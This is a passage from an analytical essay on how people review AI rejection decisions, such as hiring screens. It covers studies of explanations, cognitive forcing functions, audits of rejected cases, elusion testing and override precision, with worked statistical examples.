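| First thought | Is the system right? | Nine years of experience may be enough |
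| Evidence on offer | The missing licence, as the reason for rejecting her | Her experience, in favour; the missing licence and the gap, against |
| Next step | Check whether the reason is true | Look for whatever would prove the hunch wrong |
| Decision | Accept or override the rejection | Advance or reject |

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three, without ranking them, and lets the doctor open each one to see which features of the lesion fit it and which don't. Screening has only two outcomes, so the software has nothing to narrow down, and the reviewer gets only part of the benefit Miller has in mind.

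### Reasons on both sides

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a display of this kind. For each piece of evidence $e$ and each possible answer $h$, it calculates a weight of evidence, $W$:

$$W = \ln \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

The weight is positive if the evidence is more common when $h$ is true, and negative if it is more common when $h$ is false. Suppose our applicant is one of the 10,000 in the earlier example, of whom 5% are suitable, and the firm has these figures:

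| Evidence | Suitable applicants | Unsuitable applicants | Weight for "suitable" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine or more years of experience | 36% | 13% | +1.02 |
| No licence | 11% | 26% | −0.86 |
| Employment gap | 18% | 20% | −0.11 |

The weights add up to 0.05, so the evidence is almost evenly balanced. Since only 5% of applicants were suitable to begin with, her chance of being suitable is 5.3%, though a reviewer could easily read balanced evidence as a 50% chance. Her chance is nearly five times the average for a rejected applicant, so her file deserves a closer look. The sum assumes that the three facts are independent and that the firm knows how common each is among suitable people, including those it turned away.

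Le and colleagues asked people to judge from six features whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Some saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. Others saw the evidence for and against all three prices, with no prediction. The second group made more accurate decisions and followed the AI's mistakes less often, though they also departed slightly more often from its correct predictions. This group focused more on the displayed evidence than on their own background knowledge, which is a problem for an approach that is supposed to make better use of human expertise.

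A newer test had less encouraging results for accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The AI was right 70% of the time. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate than people who saw only a recommendation, and they took 48.5 seconds per decision instead of 28.9. Over 9,200 files, the extra 20 seconds per decision would add about 50 hours.

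Benk and Miller argue that equal accuracy hides a difference in how much evidence people demand before saying yes. If $H$ is the share of real themes that people detect and $F$ is the share of false ones they accept, then

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)],$$

where $Z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The first number measures how well people tell real themes from false ones, and the second how much evidence they require. Recommendations lowered $c$ by 0.19 compared with no AI, and by 0.34 when they came with explanations and signs of uncertainty. Evidence without a recommendation made no significant difference to it. People who knew more about such puzzles were better at telling themes apart, but their knowledge had no effect on their threshold.

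Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of sound rejections and 20% of false ones. If a shift of 0.34 made her readier to accept grounds for rejection, but no worse at telling the two apart, she would confirm 95% of the sound rejections and 31% of the false ones. She would reinstate 69 of the 100 suitable applicants instead of 80, but also about 430 fewer unsuitable ones, so her accuracy would rise. The experiment was about spotting themes, so it is a guess that recommendations to reject would have this effect. People without AI were reluctant to say yes, and a lower threshold may have suited some of them.

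### Recording a judgement before the verdict

A system can also withhold its recommendation until the reviewer has written down her own decision. This is a cognitive forcing function, a device that interrupts a snap judgement and makes someone think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such devices to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

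In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think before relying on AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

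| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think recovered less than half of the performance they had lost by following wrong advice. Overall performance barely changed, so people with the forcing designs must have done about five points worse when the AI was right. A reviewer with the same gains and losses would find 19 more of the 100 suitable applicants but also reinstate about 450 more unsuitable ones. On a stricter measure, which also counted the choice of replacement, the drop in overreliance was not significant. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer making people decide first over making them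 wait.

The experiment gives mixed support to the claim that people liked the most effective designs least, though researchers often cite it for that finding. People who gave lower ratings for trust and preference tended to do better when the AI was wrong. But neither rating differed significantly between the forcing designs and immediate advice, with preference averaging 3.62 out of 5 for the forcing designs and 3.78 for immediate advice. People did rate the forcing designs as significantly more complex.

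Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing worked better for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, these people got the whole answer right 11% of the time with forcing and 2% without. For everyone else, the figures were 6% and 3%, which was not a significant difference. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes another test, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence.

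Having reviewers record their own judgement first doesn't rule out persuasion either. In the experiments on persuasive reasoning, the medical students and the stand-in hiring managers all gave their own answers before they saw the AI's, and its explanations still affected their final decisions.

The reviewer's first judgement also has to be reasonably accurate. Students in Cohen and colleagues' visual-puzzle experiment got only 24.6% right without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, so their unaided answers were a poor check on the AI. Experts can instead rely too much on their own judgement. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray first were then less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

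Hiding the verdict is harder in screening than it was in the experiments, because a reviewer whose queue contains only rejections knows the verdict before she opens a file. To hide it, the organisation would have to mix in about as many applications that the system had advanced. Even if it added all 800 advanced applications to the 9,200 rejections, she could always guess "rejected" and be right 92% of the time.

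### Delayed and partial explanations

Delaying the verdict requires less of the reviewer than asking her for a written decision. The delay is meant to give her time to form her own view, but she may spend it looking at her phone. Waiting 30 seconds for each of 9,200 verdicts would take about 77 hours.

Another option is to show the explanation and withhold the verdict. Le and colleagues tested this in their house-price experiment by showing one group the evidence for the AI's prediction but not the prediction itself. This group made worse decisions than the people who saw the evidence for all three prices, and made less use of the AI when it was right. In screening, the method would hide little, because anyone who reads "no licence, employment gap" can guess the verdict.

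The system could instead work out part of the answer and leave the reviewer to finish it. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and less still when they saw complete solutions. This fits the maze experiments, in which explanations helped when they made the AI's answer easy to check. Leaving out steps gives people more work, and some of that work may be checking the answer.

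### Source passages in place of a summary

The simplest way to have reviewers judge the evidence is to show it to them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess eight factual claims with help from a language model. Everyone saw the model's verdict, its percentage certainty and two documents they could click to open. Two of the three groups also saw a written explanation, either of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

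People said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. Of those given no written explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those given one. Written explanations therefore seem to replace some reading of the documents, as their critics would expect.

However, the extra reading did not measurably improve decisions. People used the model's wrong verdicts 35.5% of the time with no explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of its uncertainty. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues think their explanations did little harm because they quoted the documents, which made mistakes easier to see. The text at MIT Solve, by contrast, contained opinions on matters such as whether a project was worth a reviewer's time.

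People with lower trust in the system used the documents more and the explanations less. The correlation between trust and use of the documents was −0.29, so trust accounted for only about 8% of the variation. Because participants rated their trust after the task, it is unclear whether their distrust came before or after they checked the documents. In their comments, some described checking the documents because they distrusted the model, and others described coming to distrust it because the documents contradicted it.

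Another reason for some caution about the trust results is that the paper reports a correlation of 0.425 between trusting the model and following it, but negative correlations within all three groups. These figures can hardly all be right, because average trust did not differ between the groups. The three negative correlations average −0.29, so they may describe use of the documents instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) repeats the main correlations but calls the questionnaire measure "subjective reliance" rather than trust.

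People probably read the evidence largely because it was easy to reach. In earlier studies that linked to outside web pages, only 10% to 28% of people clicked the links. A screening system could put the relevant line of the résumé next to each reason. If the reason is a missing licence, there is no line to quote, but the system could show the closest thing it found, such as an electrician's certificate from another country, and let the reviewer decide whether it counts.

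### Explanations on request

Showing explanations only to reviewers who ask for them saves time and avoids pushing an argument on anyone, but it assumes that reviewers will ask when they need to. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested this assumption in experiments. The school's AI Institute summarises them in *Explanations on Mute*.

Participants acted as loan officers and decided how to divide a real, interest-free loan of $10,000 between two unemployed borrowers. An AI had classed one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation. People who earned a bonus when the loan was repaid were more likely than others to view the scores, but also more likely to avoid the explanations, especially if they knew the explanations could involve race and gender. When Chan replaced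 the demographic details with arbitrary ones, this difference in avoidance almost disappeared. The bonus had apparently made people avoid learning that a profitable choice might be discriminatory.

A second experiment had no conflict between profit and fairness. The AI had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because of a two-year employment gap, and participants said how much they would pay to find out whether the gap was the cause. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years studying full-time for a professional certificate. The amount they would pay fell by 25.6%, even though the new information should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap had caused the label, the label was probably wrong. The amount rose only when Chan led participants through this logic, and then by 23.7%.

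A reviewer who knows that an applicant's gap was parental leave could make the same mistake. She may feel she already understands the case and not ask for the explanation, which would show her whether the system had penalised the gap. If her organisation rewards her for clearing files quickly, she has another reason not to ask. The organisation might do better to show the explanation automatically whenever a reviewer enters a fact the system didn't have.

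### Explanations that depend on the reviewer's trust

The system could also decide when to explain itself. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave laypeople school science questions and gave doctors descriptions of invented patients to diagnose. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw the AI's advice, answered again, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

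The doctors' trust in the AI affected how they used its next piece of advice. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

In later experiments, the software showed a supporting explanation only when trust was below 5. Underreliance at those moments fell by 13–31%. Overreliance did not rise enough to cancel the benefit, so the explanations had not simply made people more willing to agree with the AI. When trust was above 8, the software gave reasons why the AI might be wrong, and overreliance fell by 10–23%. Always showing either kind of explanation helped less and sometimes did harm. A ten-second pause before the final decision also reduced overreliance when trust was high.

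These results from small groups of 20 to 30 people are encouraging, but the method depends on telling people after every problem whether the AI was right, and screening rarely provides that feedback. A reviewer would also have to keep rating her trust in the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring trust from earlier problems, and none could reliably detect when it was high or low.

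The software also responds to how much people trust the AI, whether or not that level of trust is appropriate. High trust is reasonable when a system is right about nearly all its rejections, but the reviewer still has to find the wrong ones. Low trust may also be reasonable if she has noticed that the system misreads foreign qualifications. A supporting explanation could then lead her to dismiss a justified suspicion.

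### Choosing which rejections to slow down for

Two minutes on each of 9,200 rejections comes to about 307 hours, or nearly eight working weeks for one person. Miller recommends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, and accepts that recommendations may be better for decisions at scale. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise says evaluative AI best suits experts who have time to explore their options. Screening decisions have high stakes for applicants, but they are frequent, and few reviewers could keep up that much effort for weeks.

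An organisation could therefore save the slower treatment for some of the rejections. If it takes $t$ extra minutes per file, a share $p$ of those files are false rejections, and it raises the chance of catching each one by $\Delta$, then the time spent for every additional false rejection found is

$$\frac{t}{p\,\Delta}.$$

At two minutes per file and with a $\Delta$ of one half, reviewing all 9,200 rejections takes about six hours for each extra suitable applicant. Suppose that the 1,000 rejected applicants closest to the cut-off include 40 of the 100 suitable ones. Reviewing only those 1,000 would take 33 hours in total, or 100 minutes for each extra suitable applicant. Reviewing the other 8,200 would take about nine hours for each one. If the organisation mixed the 800 advanced applications in with the 1,000 to hide the verdicts, the total would rise from 33 hours to 60.

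Closeness to the cut-off is a sensible first criterion for deciding when reviewers should slow down, but not the only one. Slowing down is more useful when the reviewer has information that the system lacks, because her judgement then adds something new. It is also more useful when the rejection rests on an opinion, since she can check a factual reason in seconds. When mistakes could leave a child in danger, it may be reasonable to spend nine hours finding each one.

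All of these criteria can miss a confident mistake. If our maintenance applicant did hold a licence and the software failed to read it, she should have scored 68, but her score of 48 could easily leave her outside the nearest thousand. A reviewer who glanced at "licence not shown" might catch the error. Otherwise, someone would probably find it only by checking rejections at random.

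## The case for basing trust on audits of rejected cases

Checking a random sample of rejections can uncover mistakes that the system made with full confidence. It also shows roughly how common mistakes are, which no explanation of a single case can do. A reviewer who reads that the maintenance applicant lacked a licence doesn't learn whether the system wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand or one in ten. She needs to know that rate to decide how closely to check the other rejections.

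Supporters of audits want reviewers to base their trust in a system on the error rate that auditors measure in a random sample of its rejections. This works even if the system gives no reasons, or gives reasons that don't reflect how it decided, because the auditors judge only its decisions.

### What a sample of 300 can show

In the example of 10,000 applications, 100 of the 9,200 rejections are wrong, or about 1.1%. A random sample of 300 rejections would contain about three of them, and reading it would take 15 hours at three minutes a file. It could also contain none, with a probability of about

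$$(1 - 0.011)^{300} \approx 0.04.$$

If an auditor finds no mistakes in a sample of 300 rejections, there may still be some among the rest. She can set an upper limit by finding the error rate at which a sample of this size would contain no mistakes 5% of the time. Solving $(1-p)^{300} = 0.05$ gives a $p$ of about 1%, so she can be 95% confident that no more than about 92 of the 9,200 rejections are wrong. Here the true number is 100, so this would be one of the unlucky audits that set the limit too low.

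If she finds three mistakes, the 95% range for the error rate is 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 20 to 265 suitable people rejected. The system advanced 400 suitable people, so it may be missing anywhere from 5% to 40% of all suitable applicants. If its error rate doubled, so that it rejected 200 suitable people, a sample of 300 would still contain three or fewer of them about one time in ten.

An audit of about 300 rejected cases can rule out a terrible system, because if a tenth of the rejections were wrong, the sample would contain about 30 mistakes. It can't reliably detect a moderate decline in accuracy. To measure the error rate to within half a percentage point, the organisation would have to read about 1,400 files, which would take 70 hours.

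### Sampling more heavily near the cut-off

Suppose again that the 1,000 rejected applicants closest to the cut-off include 40 of the 100 suitable ones. The auditor could take half of her sample from those 1,000 and half from the other 8,200. A typical result would be:

| | Nearest 1,000 | Other 8,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Files read | 150 | 150 |
| Suitable applicants found | 6 | 1 |
| Rejections that each file represents | 6.7 | 54.7 |
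| Estimated suitable applicants | 40 | 55 |

She has to weight the two groups differently, because she read a much larger share of the first. If $N_h$ is the number of rejections in a group, $n_h$ the number she read and $x_h$ the number of mistakes she found, the estimated total is

$$\sum_h N_h \, \frac{x_h}{n_h} = 1{,}000 \times \frac{6}{150} + 8{,}200 \times \frac{1}{150} \approx 95.$$

If she forgot the weights and applied 7 out of 300 to the whole pile, she would estimate 215, more than twice the true number.

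The even split finds about seven false rejections instead of three, which gives the organisation more mistakes to learn from. But it makes the estimated total slightly less accurate. The standard error, roughly how far the estimate typically misses by, is 58 people with the even split and 54 with a simple random sample. Taking 66 files from near the cut-off and 234 from the rest would lower it to 51. The benefit is larger when mistakes cluster more tightly near the cut-off. If 80 of the 100 suitable people were among the nearest 1,000, the best split would lower the standard error to 38.

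### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers already run audits like this. In American lawsuits, each side has to hand over the documents that bear on the case, known as responsive documents, and software often helps pick them out of millions. An elusion test estimates how many responsive documents the process has missed. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation, Part II*, published by ACEDS, an association of legal-technology specialists, describes the procedure. The team randomly samples the documents it plans neither to hand over nor to have people read, and uses the share of responsive ones in the sample to estimate the share in the whole discard pile.

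The company Biomet used keywords to cut 19.5 million documents to 3.9 million, according to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana. A random sample then indicated, with 99% confidence, that between 0.55% and 1.33% of the unselected documents were responsive.

That amounts to between 86,000 and 207,000 responsive documents. The order also estimates that 1.37% to 2.47% of the original 19.5 million were responsive. If we take the middle of each range, the keywords discarded about 40% of all the responsive documents. A system can therefore have a low error rate among its rejections and still lose a large share of the good cases, as in the hiring example, where 1.1% of rejections are wrong but a fifth of suitable people are rejected.

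For this reason, some tests also estimate recall, the share of all responsive documents that the process found. Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing*, a guide to a document-review program, describes two versions of the test. The first samples only uncoded documents below the cut-off, while the second samples everything and also calculates recall. The guide recommends the second to anyone who is unsure which to use.

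The choice of which documents to sample can greatly change an audit's result. Legal IT Insider's *Gen AI TAR* describes a study in which a team sampled its discarded documents in the standard way and concluded that it had found 100% of the responsive material. A random sample of the whole collection put the figure at 64%. Reviewers had wrongly marked some responsive documents as irrelevant, and those documents had gone into the software's training data, which the standard check didn't cover. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* recommends also sampling the documents that people have already reviewed. In screening, an audit that covered only unread rejections would similarly miss every false rejection that a reviewer had confirmed.

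The people with the most at stake in an audit may not get to see its result. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that in a 2026 case against LinkedIn, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused to make the company disclose elusion estimates for its AI document review. LinkedIn did have people check samples from each category of documents, according to DLA Piper (2026). New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) explains that the other side needed to show a "specific deficiency" in the process, which must be hard without the estimates. In *Winfield v. City of New York*, by contrast, the court partly granted a request that included samples of documents the city had marked as non-responsive.

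### Testing below the line at a bank

Banks use software to look for signs of money laundering. When a transaction triggers an alert, an investigator decides whether to send the authorities a suspicious activity report. In below-the-line testing, the bank also has investigators examine a sample of transactions that fell just short of triggering an alert. If many of them turn out to be suspicious, the threshold is too high.

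From 2007, U.S. Bank tested samples of transactions that fell below its alert limits, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crimes agency. The bank's software ran 22 kinds of query, and the bank capped the number of alerts from the six that produced the most. In November 2011, its staff concluded that over the previous year an average of 50% of the sampled transactions had led to a suspicious activity report.

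Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds. Instead, the bank stopped the testing in April 2012. It had about 30 investigators, and an employee noted that the number of alerts they worked on depended increasingly on staffing levels. A later review of only part of the period found that the bank had failed to report over $318 million in suspicious activity because alerts were suppressed. The bank filed 1,528 reports late. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty for this and other violations.

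The 50% applies only to transactions just below the limits, so it doesn't measure how much suspicious activity the software missed overall. It was still more than enough to show that the limits were wrong. The audit didn't help because the bank would have had to hire people to act on the result.

### Blind second review in medical screening

A second reviewer can instead examine every case without knowing what the first decided. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 mammograms from the Dutch breast-screening programme. Two radiologists from a team of 13 read each mammogram separately, and the woman went for further examination if either was concerned.

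The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The first readers had therefore missed at least 82 cancers among the 96,085 women they considered clear, about one for every 1,170 women. The second reading raised the number of cancers found by 13% but also led to 530 unnecessary recalls.

A sample estimates how many mistakes there are, while a full second reading also identifies the people wrongly rejected, so those decisions can be corrected. Reading all 9,200 rejections would take a second person another 460 hours. The reading would be most useful if that person didn't know the first decision. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites evidence that blinded readers recall more women and detect more cancers than readers who know their colleague's opinion. British reporting systems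 nevertheless let the second reader look up the first reader's decision. Earlier European guidance recommended blinding, but the latest version recommends it only for research studies, according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*.

### Advisers that were wrong every time

Organisations would have less need to measure how often a system is wrong if reviewers could tell unaided. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can tell.

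The first three experiments had 123, 128 and 420 psychology undergraduates. Each student answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, such as whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size, and rated their confidence in each answer. Everyone in the first two experiments and 203 students in the third then discussed five of the questions with a language model, GPT-4.5, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The other students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. The model argued for the right answer to each of the first four questions in some groups, and for the wrong answer to each in others. On the fifth question it always argued against the student's answer. Some students learned the correct answer after every question, and others never did.

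The table shows how often the students who talked with the model switched to its answer on the fifth question.

| Student's first answer | Learned correct answers? | Model had been right every time | Model had been wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, students relied much less on a model that had been wrong. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. The model changed 89% of the answers that students had held with low confidence and 44% of those held with high confidence.

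The students without feedback noticed some of the model's errors. In the third experiment, when those who talked with the model initially disagreed with it, they accepted 48% of its wrong answers to the first four questions and 81% of its right ones. In the second, students without feedback also said afterwards that the unreliable model had been wrong more often. But noticing these mistakes didn't make them more cautious on the fifth question. A reviewer might likewise overturn several bad rejections and still trust the system as much as before, because nobody has confirmed that she was right.

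In a fourth experiment with 386 people recruited online, some participants acted as advisers, and everyone who received advice also received feedback. People switched to GPT-5's answer 90% of the time if it had been right on all four earlier questions and 55% of the time if it had been right on two. They followed it readily even on the first question. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls only when people see evidence of errors.

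These results support telling reviewers the truth about past decisions, but they don't show that an audit figure would have the same effect. The students learned the right answer to each question within minutes, whereas an auditor might report only that three of last month's 300 sampled rejections were wrong. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on systems described to them as more accurate, so a figure alone probably has some influence. The students also had no financial reason to be right, and the model was arguing for assigned answers rather than making unintended mistakes. An organisation could bring its audit closer to the experiment by telling each reviewer which of the sampled files she had judged wrongly.

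### Confidence figures and deferral to people

An audit can also show whether the system's stated confidence is accurate. An employer normally can't check this for rejections because it never sees how rejected applicants would have performed (the selective labels problem), but the auditor's judgements can stand in for the missing outcomes. The auditor groups the sampled rejections by the probability of being suitable that the system gave them, then compares that probability with the share of each group she judged suitable.

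Suppose the system gives the 1,000 applicants nearest the cut-off an average 2% chance of being suitable. The auditor found 6 suitable people among the 150 she read, or 4%, so the system appears to understate their chances by half. But with only six cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5% to 8.5%, so the system's estimate of 2% could still be right.

Better probabilities let the organisation decide which cases to defer, meaning that the system makes no decision and passes them to a person. If reading a file takes $t$ minutes, the reader recognises a suitable applicant with probability $q$, and the organisation would spend up to $V$ minutes to save one, it should defer every case whose probability $p$ of being suitable satisfies

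$$p > \frac{t}{qV}.$$

Suppose a reader takes three minutes per file and recognises 80% of suitable applicants, and the organisation allows up to three hours of reading for each one saved. A rejected file is then worth reading if the applicant's chance of being suitable is above 3 / (0.8 × 180), or 2.1%. The organisation would leave the 1,000 rejections nearest the cutoff to the software if it relied on the system's estimate of 2%, but would send them all to a person if it used the audited figure of 4%. Either way, the other 8,200, with an average chance of 0.7%, would mostly stay rejected.

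German breast screening has used a similar division of labour. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that the AI tagged 56.7% of 461,818 examinations as normal. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" prompted a second look. The AI left the remaining cases to the radiologists.

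Radiologists still read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal, so they could catch some of its mistakes. When they used the AI, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations, or about one in 7,700. When they worked without it, they found 25 among 107,164 examinations that it would have tagged as normal, or about one in 4,300. The tag may have made them less watchful, but the two groups of examinations also differed, because radiologists' reading habits had put a larger share of normal ones in the AI group.

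A calibration can go out of date when the cases change. Researchers tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past examinations and then ran it alongside normal care at 12 British sites. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the live cases differed enough from the past ones that the researchers had to reset the threshold. An employer that pooled four quarterly audits of 300 files could narrow its estimate considerably, but only if neither the software nor the applicant pool had changed during the year.

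### When the auditors are wrong

All these calculations treat the auditor's judgement as the truth. Suppose she recognises 80% of the suitable applicants she reads, but also mistakes 1% of the unsuitable ones for suitable. The error rate she measures would be

$$0.8 \times 0.011 + 0.01 \times 0.989 \approx 0.019,$$

which suggests about 171 false rejections instead of 100. More than half of the mistakes she reports would be her own. When real mistakes are this rare, even a very careful auditor can produce a badly inflated figure.

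Medical screening has better ways of checking, and they show that experts miss many cases. In the Dutch programme, 162 women cleared by screening developed cancer before their next appointment. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that Scottish researchers added AI to the routine screening of 10,889 women and found 11 cancers beyond the 106 that the usual process had detected.

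The measured error rate can also depend heavily on what counts as an error. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* looked at the 70% of Norwegian examinations that an AI scored as least suspicious. These examinations included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening (1.8%) and 625 of the 1,812 cancers that were diagnosed between screenings (34.5%). Counting both kinds as errors, rather than only the first, makes the AI's error rate nearly seven times as high.

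Some of those 625 may not have been mistakes, because the cancer may have been invisible or absent at the time. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women whose cancers appeared between screenings. The radiologists saw possible signs of cancer in only 37 of the women.

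An employer usually has nothing like a later diagnosis to check its rejections against. It could interview a few of the rejected applicants in the sample, or even hire some. A change in the law once forced the medical school in Houston to admit students it had turned down. If the employer does neither, its audit measures only how often one person disagrees with the software. At la Caixa, reviewers reinstated 38% of the applications that the model had flagged, and nobody knows how many of those the model had judged correctly.

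### Rare groups and single cases

A random sample can easily miss a serious problem that affects few people. Suppose 184 of the 9,200 rejected applicants, or 2%, hold foreign licences, and the system wrongly rejects 18 of them because it can't read the documents. A sample of 300 would include only about six people with foreign licences, and more than half the time it would include none of the 18. The organisation could read all 184 files in about nine hours, but only if it already suspected that foreign licences were a problem. The system's stated reasons can help, because a reviewer who sees "licence not shown" beside a scanned foreign licence may be the first to suspect it.

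An overall error rate also doesn't help the reviewer decide what to do with the file in front of her. If she learns that 98.9% of rejections are right, the sensible response to any one of them is to confirm it, and she may reasonably stop opening files. The same audit could show that the system misses a fifth of suitable applicants, which would probably make her more careful, but she still wouldn't know where to look.

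Error rates for smaller groups would be more useful to the reviewer. The auditor in the example found mistakes in 4% of the files near the cut-off and in 0.7% of the rest, so she could start with the files near the cut-off. The organisation could also audit each reason code separately. If 5% of the "licence not shown" rejections proved wrong and almost none of the "insufficient experience" ones did, she would know which reasons to check against the file.

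## Whether overrides correct the system's errors

A reviewer may know from an audit that "licence not shown" rejections are often wrong, but she still has to choose which to overturn. Her overrides will bring back some suitable applicants and some people the system was right to reject. Whether she improves on the system depends on the balance between the two, which the override rate doesn't measure.

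### Precision and recall

In the running example, 100 of the 9,200 rejections are wrong. Suppose a reviewer goes through all the rejections and reinstates 200 people, 40 of whom are suitable.

| | Reinstated | Left rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Unsuitable | 160 | 8,940 | 9,100 |
| Total | 200 | 9,000 | 9,200 |

Override precision is the share of overrides that are right, here 40 out of 200, or 20%. Override recall is the share of the system's mistakes that the overrides correct, here 40 out of 100, or 40%. Her override rate is 2.2%, and the three figures are connected:

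$$\text{override rate} = \text{error rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}} = 1.1\% \times \frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 2.2\%.$$

The override rate therefore limits recall. Since precision can't exceed 100%, recall can't exceed the override rate divided by the error rate. A reviewer who overrides 0.5% of these rejections must have missed more than half of the mistakes, however good her judgement.

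Precision is easier to measure than recall, because the organisation can interview the 200 people the reviewer reinstated, while the 60 suitable people she missed are still among 9,000 rejections. If an auditor read 300 of those rejections and found two suitable people, the 95% confidence interval for the number missed would run from about 7 to 215, which would put the reviewer's recall between 16% and 85%.

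### When an override pays

A precision of 20% sounds poor, since four out of five overrides are mistakes. Whether it is good enough depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $r$ be how many times worse it is to leave a suitable applicant rejected than to reinstate an unsuitable one, and let $p$ be the chance that a particular rejection is wrong. Confirming the rejection has an expected cost of $rp$, and overturning it has an expected cost of $1-p$. The override pays if

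$$rp > 1-p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

For a batch of overrides, precision takes the place of $p$. At 20%, the reviewer's overrides do more good than harm if missing a suitable applicant is more than four times as bad as a needless reinstatement. Most employers would probably agree that it is if a needless reinstatement means half an hour of interviewing. Overall accuracy would still fall, from 98.9% to 97.6%, because she corrects 40 mistakes and makes 160 new ones.

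A reviewer's overrides can have good average precision even when many of them do more harm than good. Suppose $r$ is 10, so an override needs a 9% chance of being right. The reviewer starts overriding more readily, reinstates another 200 people and finds 10 more suitable ones. Her precision over all 400 is 12.5%, which is still above 9%, but her precision on the second 200 was only 5%, so those overrides did more harm than good. An organisation that wants to know whether its reviewers should override more or less often needs to measure the precision of the overrides they were least sure about.

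### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

A software fault at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline let researchers see how often experienced reviewers depart from wrong scores. After introducing its 1-to-20 risk score, the county discovered that database queries had been returning zeros for some facts about families. The software had therefore displayed some wrong scores, although most scores were correct or nearly so. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the score each report should have had and compared it with the one the worker saw.

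The data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. They exclude reports without a score, reports the county was legally required to investigate, and families already under investigation. Workers investigated about 45% of the remaining reports both before and after the county introduced the score, but the kinds of reports they chose changed. Among reports whose correct placement score was 18 or higher, they investigated 58% before and 71% after, so they were paying attention to the tool.

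Workers needed a supervisor's approval to turn down a report labelled "mandatory screen-in", but they still turned down 34% of the reports that displayed the label. They turned down 43% of those that displayed it only because of the fault. The rate for correctly labelled reports must therefore be below 34%, but the paper has no separate figure for it.

These two percentages are enough to work out how selective the overrides were. If a share $w$ of the displayed labels was wrong, then the share of overridden labels that were wrong is

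$$w \times \frac{0.43}{0.34} \approx 1.26\,w.$$

The labels that workers overrode were only about a quarter more likely to be wrong than labels picked at random. This is a rough measure of the overrides' precision, because a worker can have a good reason to turn down a report with a correct label.

Workers did better with scores that were too low. These errors matter more here because understating a report's risk is the hotline's equivalent of a false rejection.

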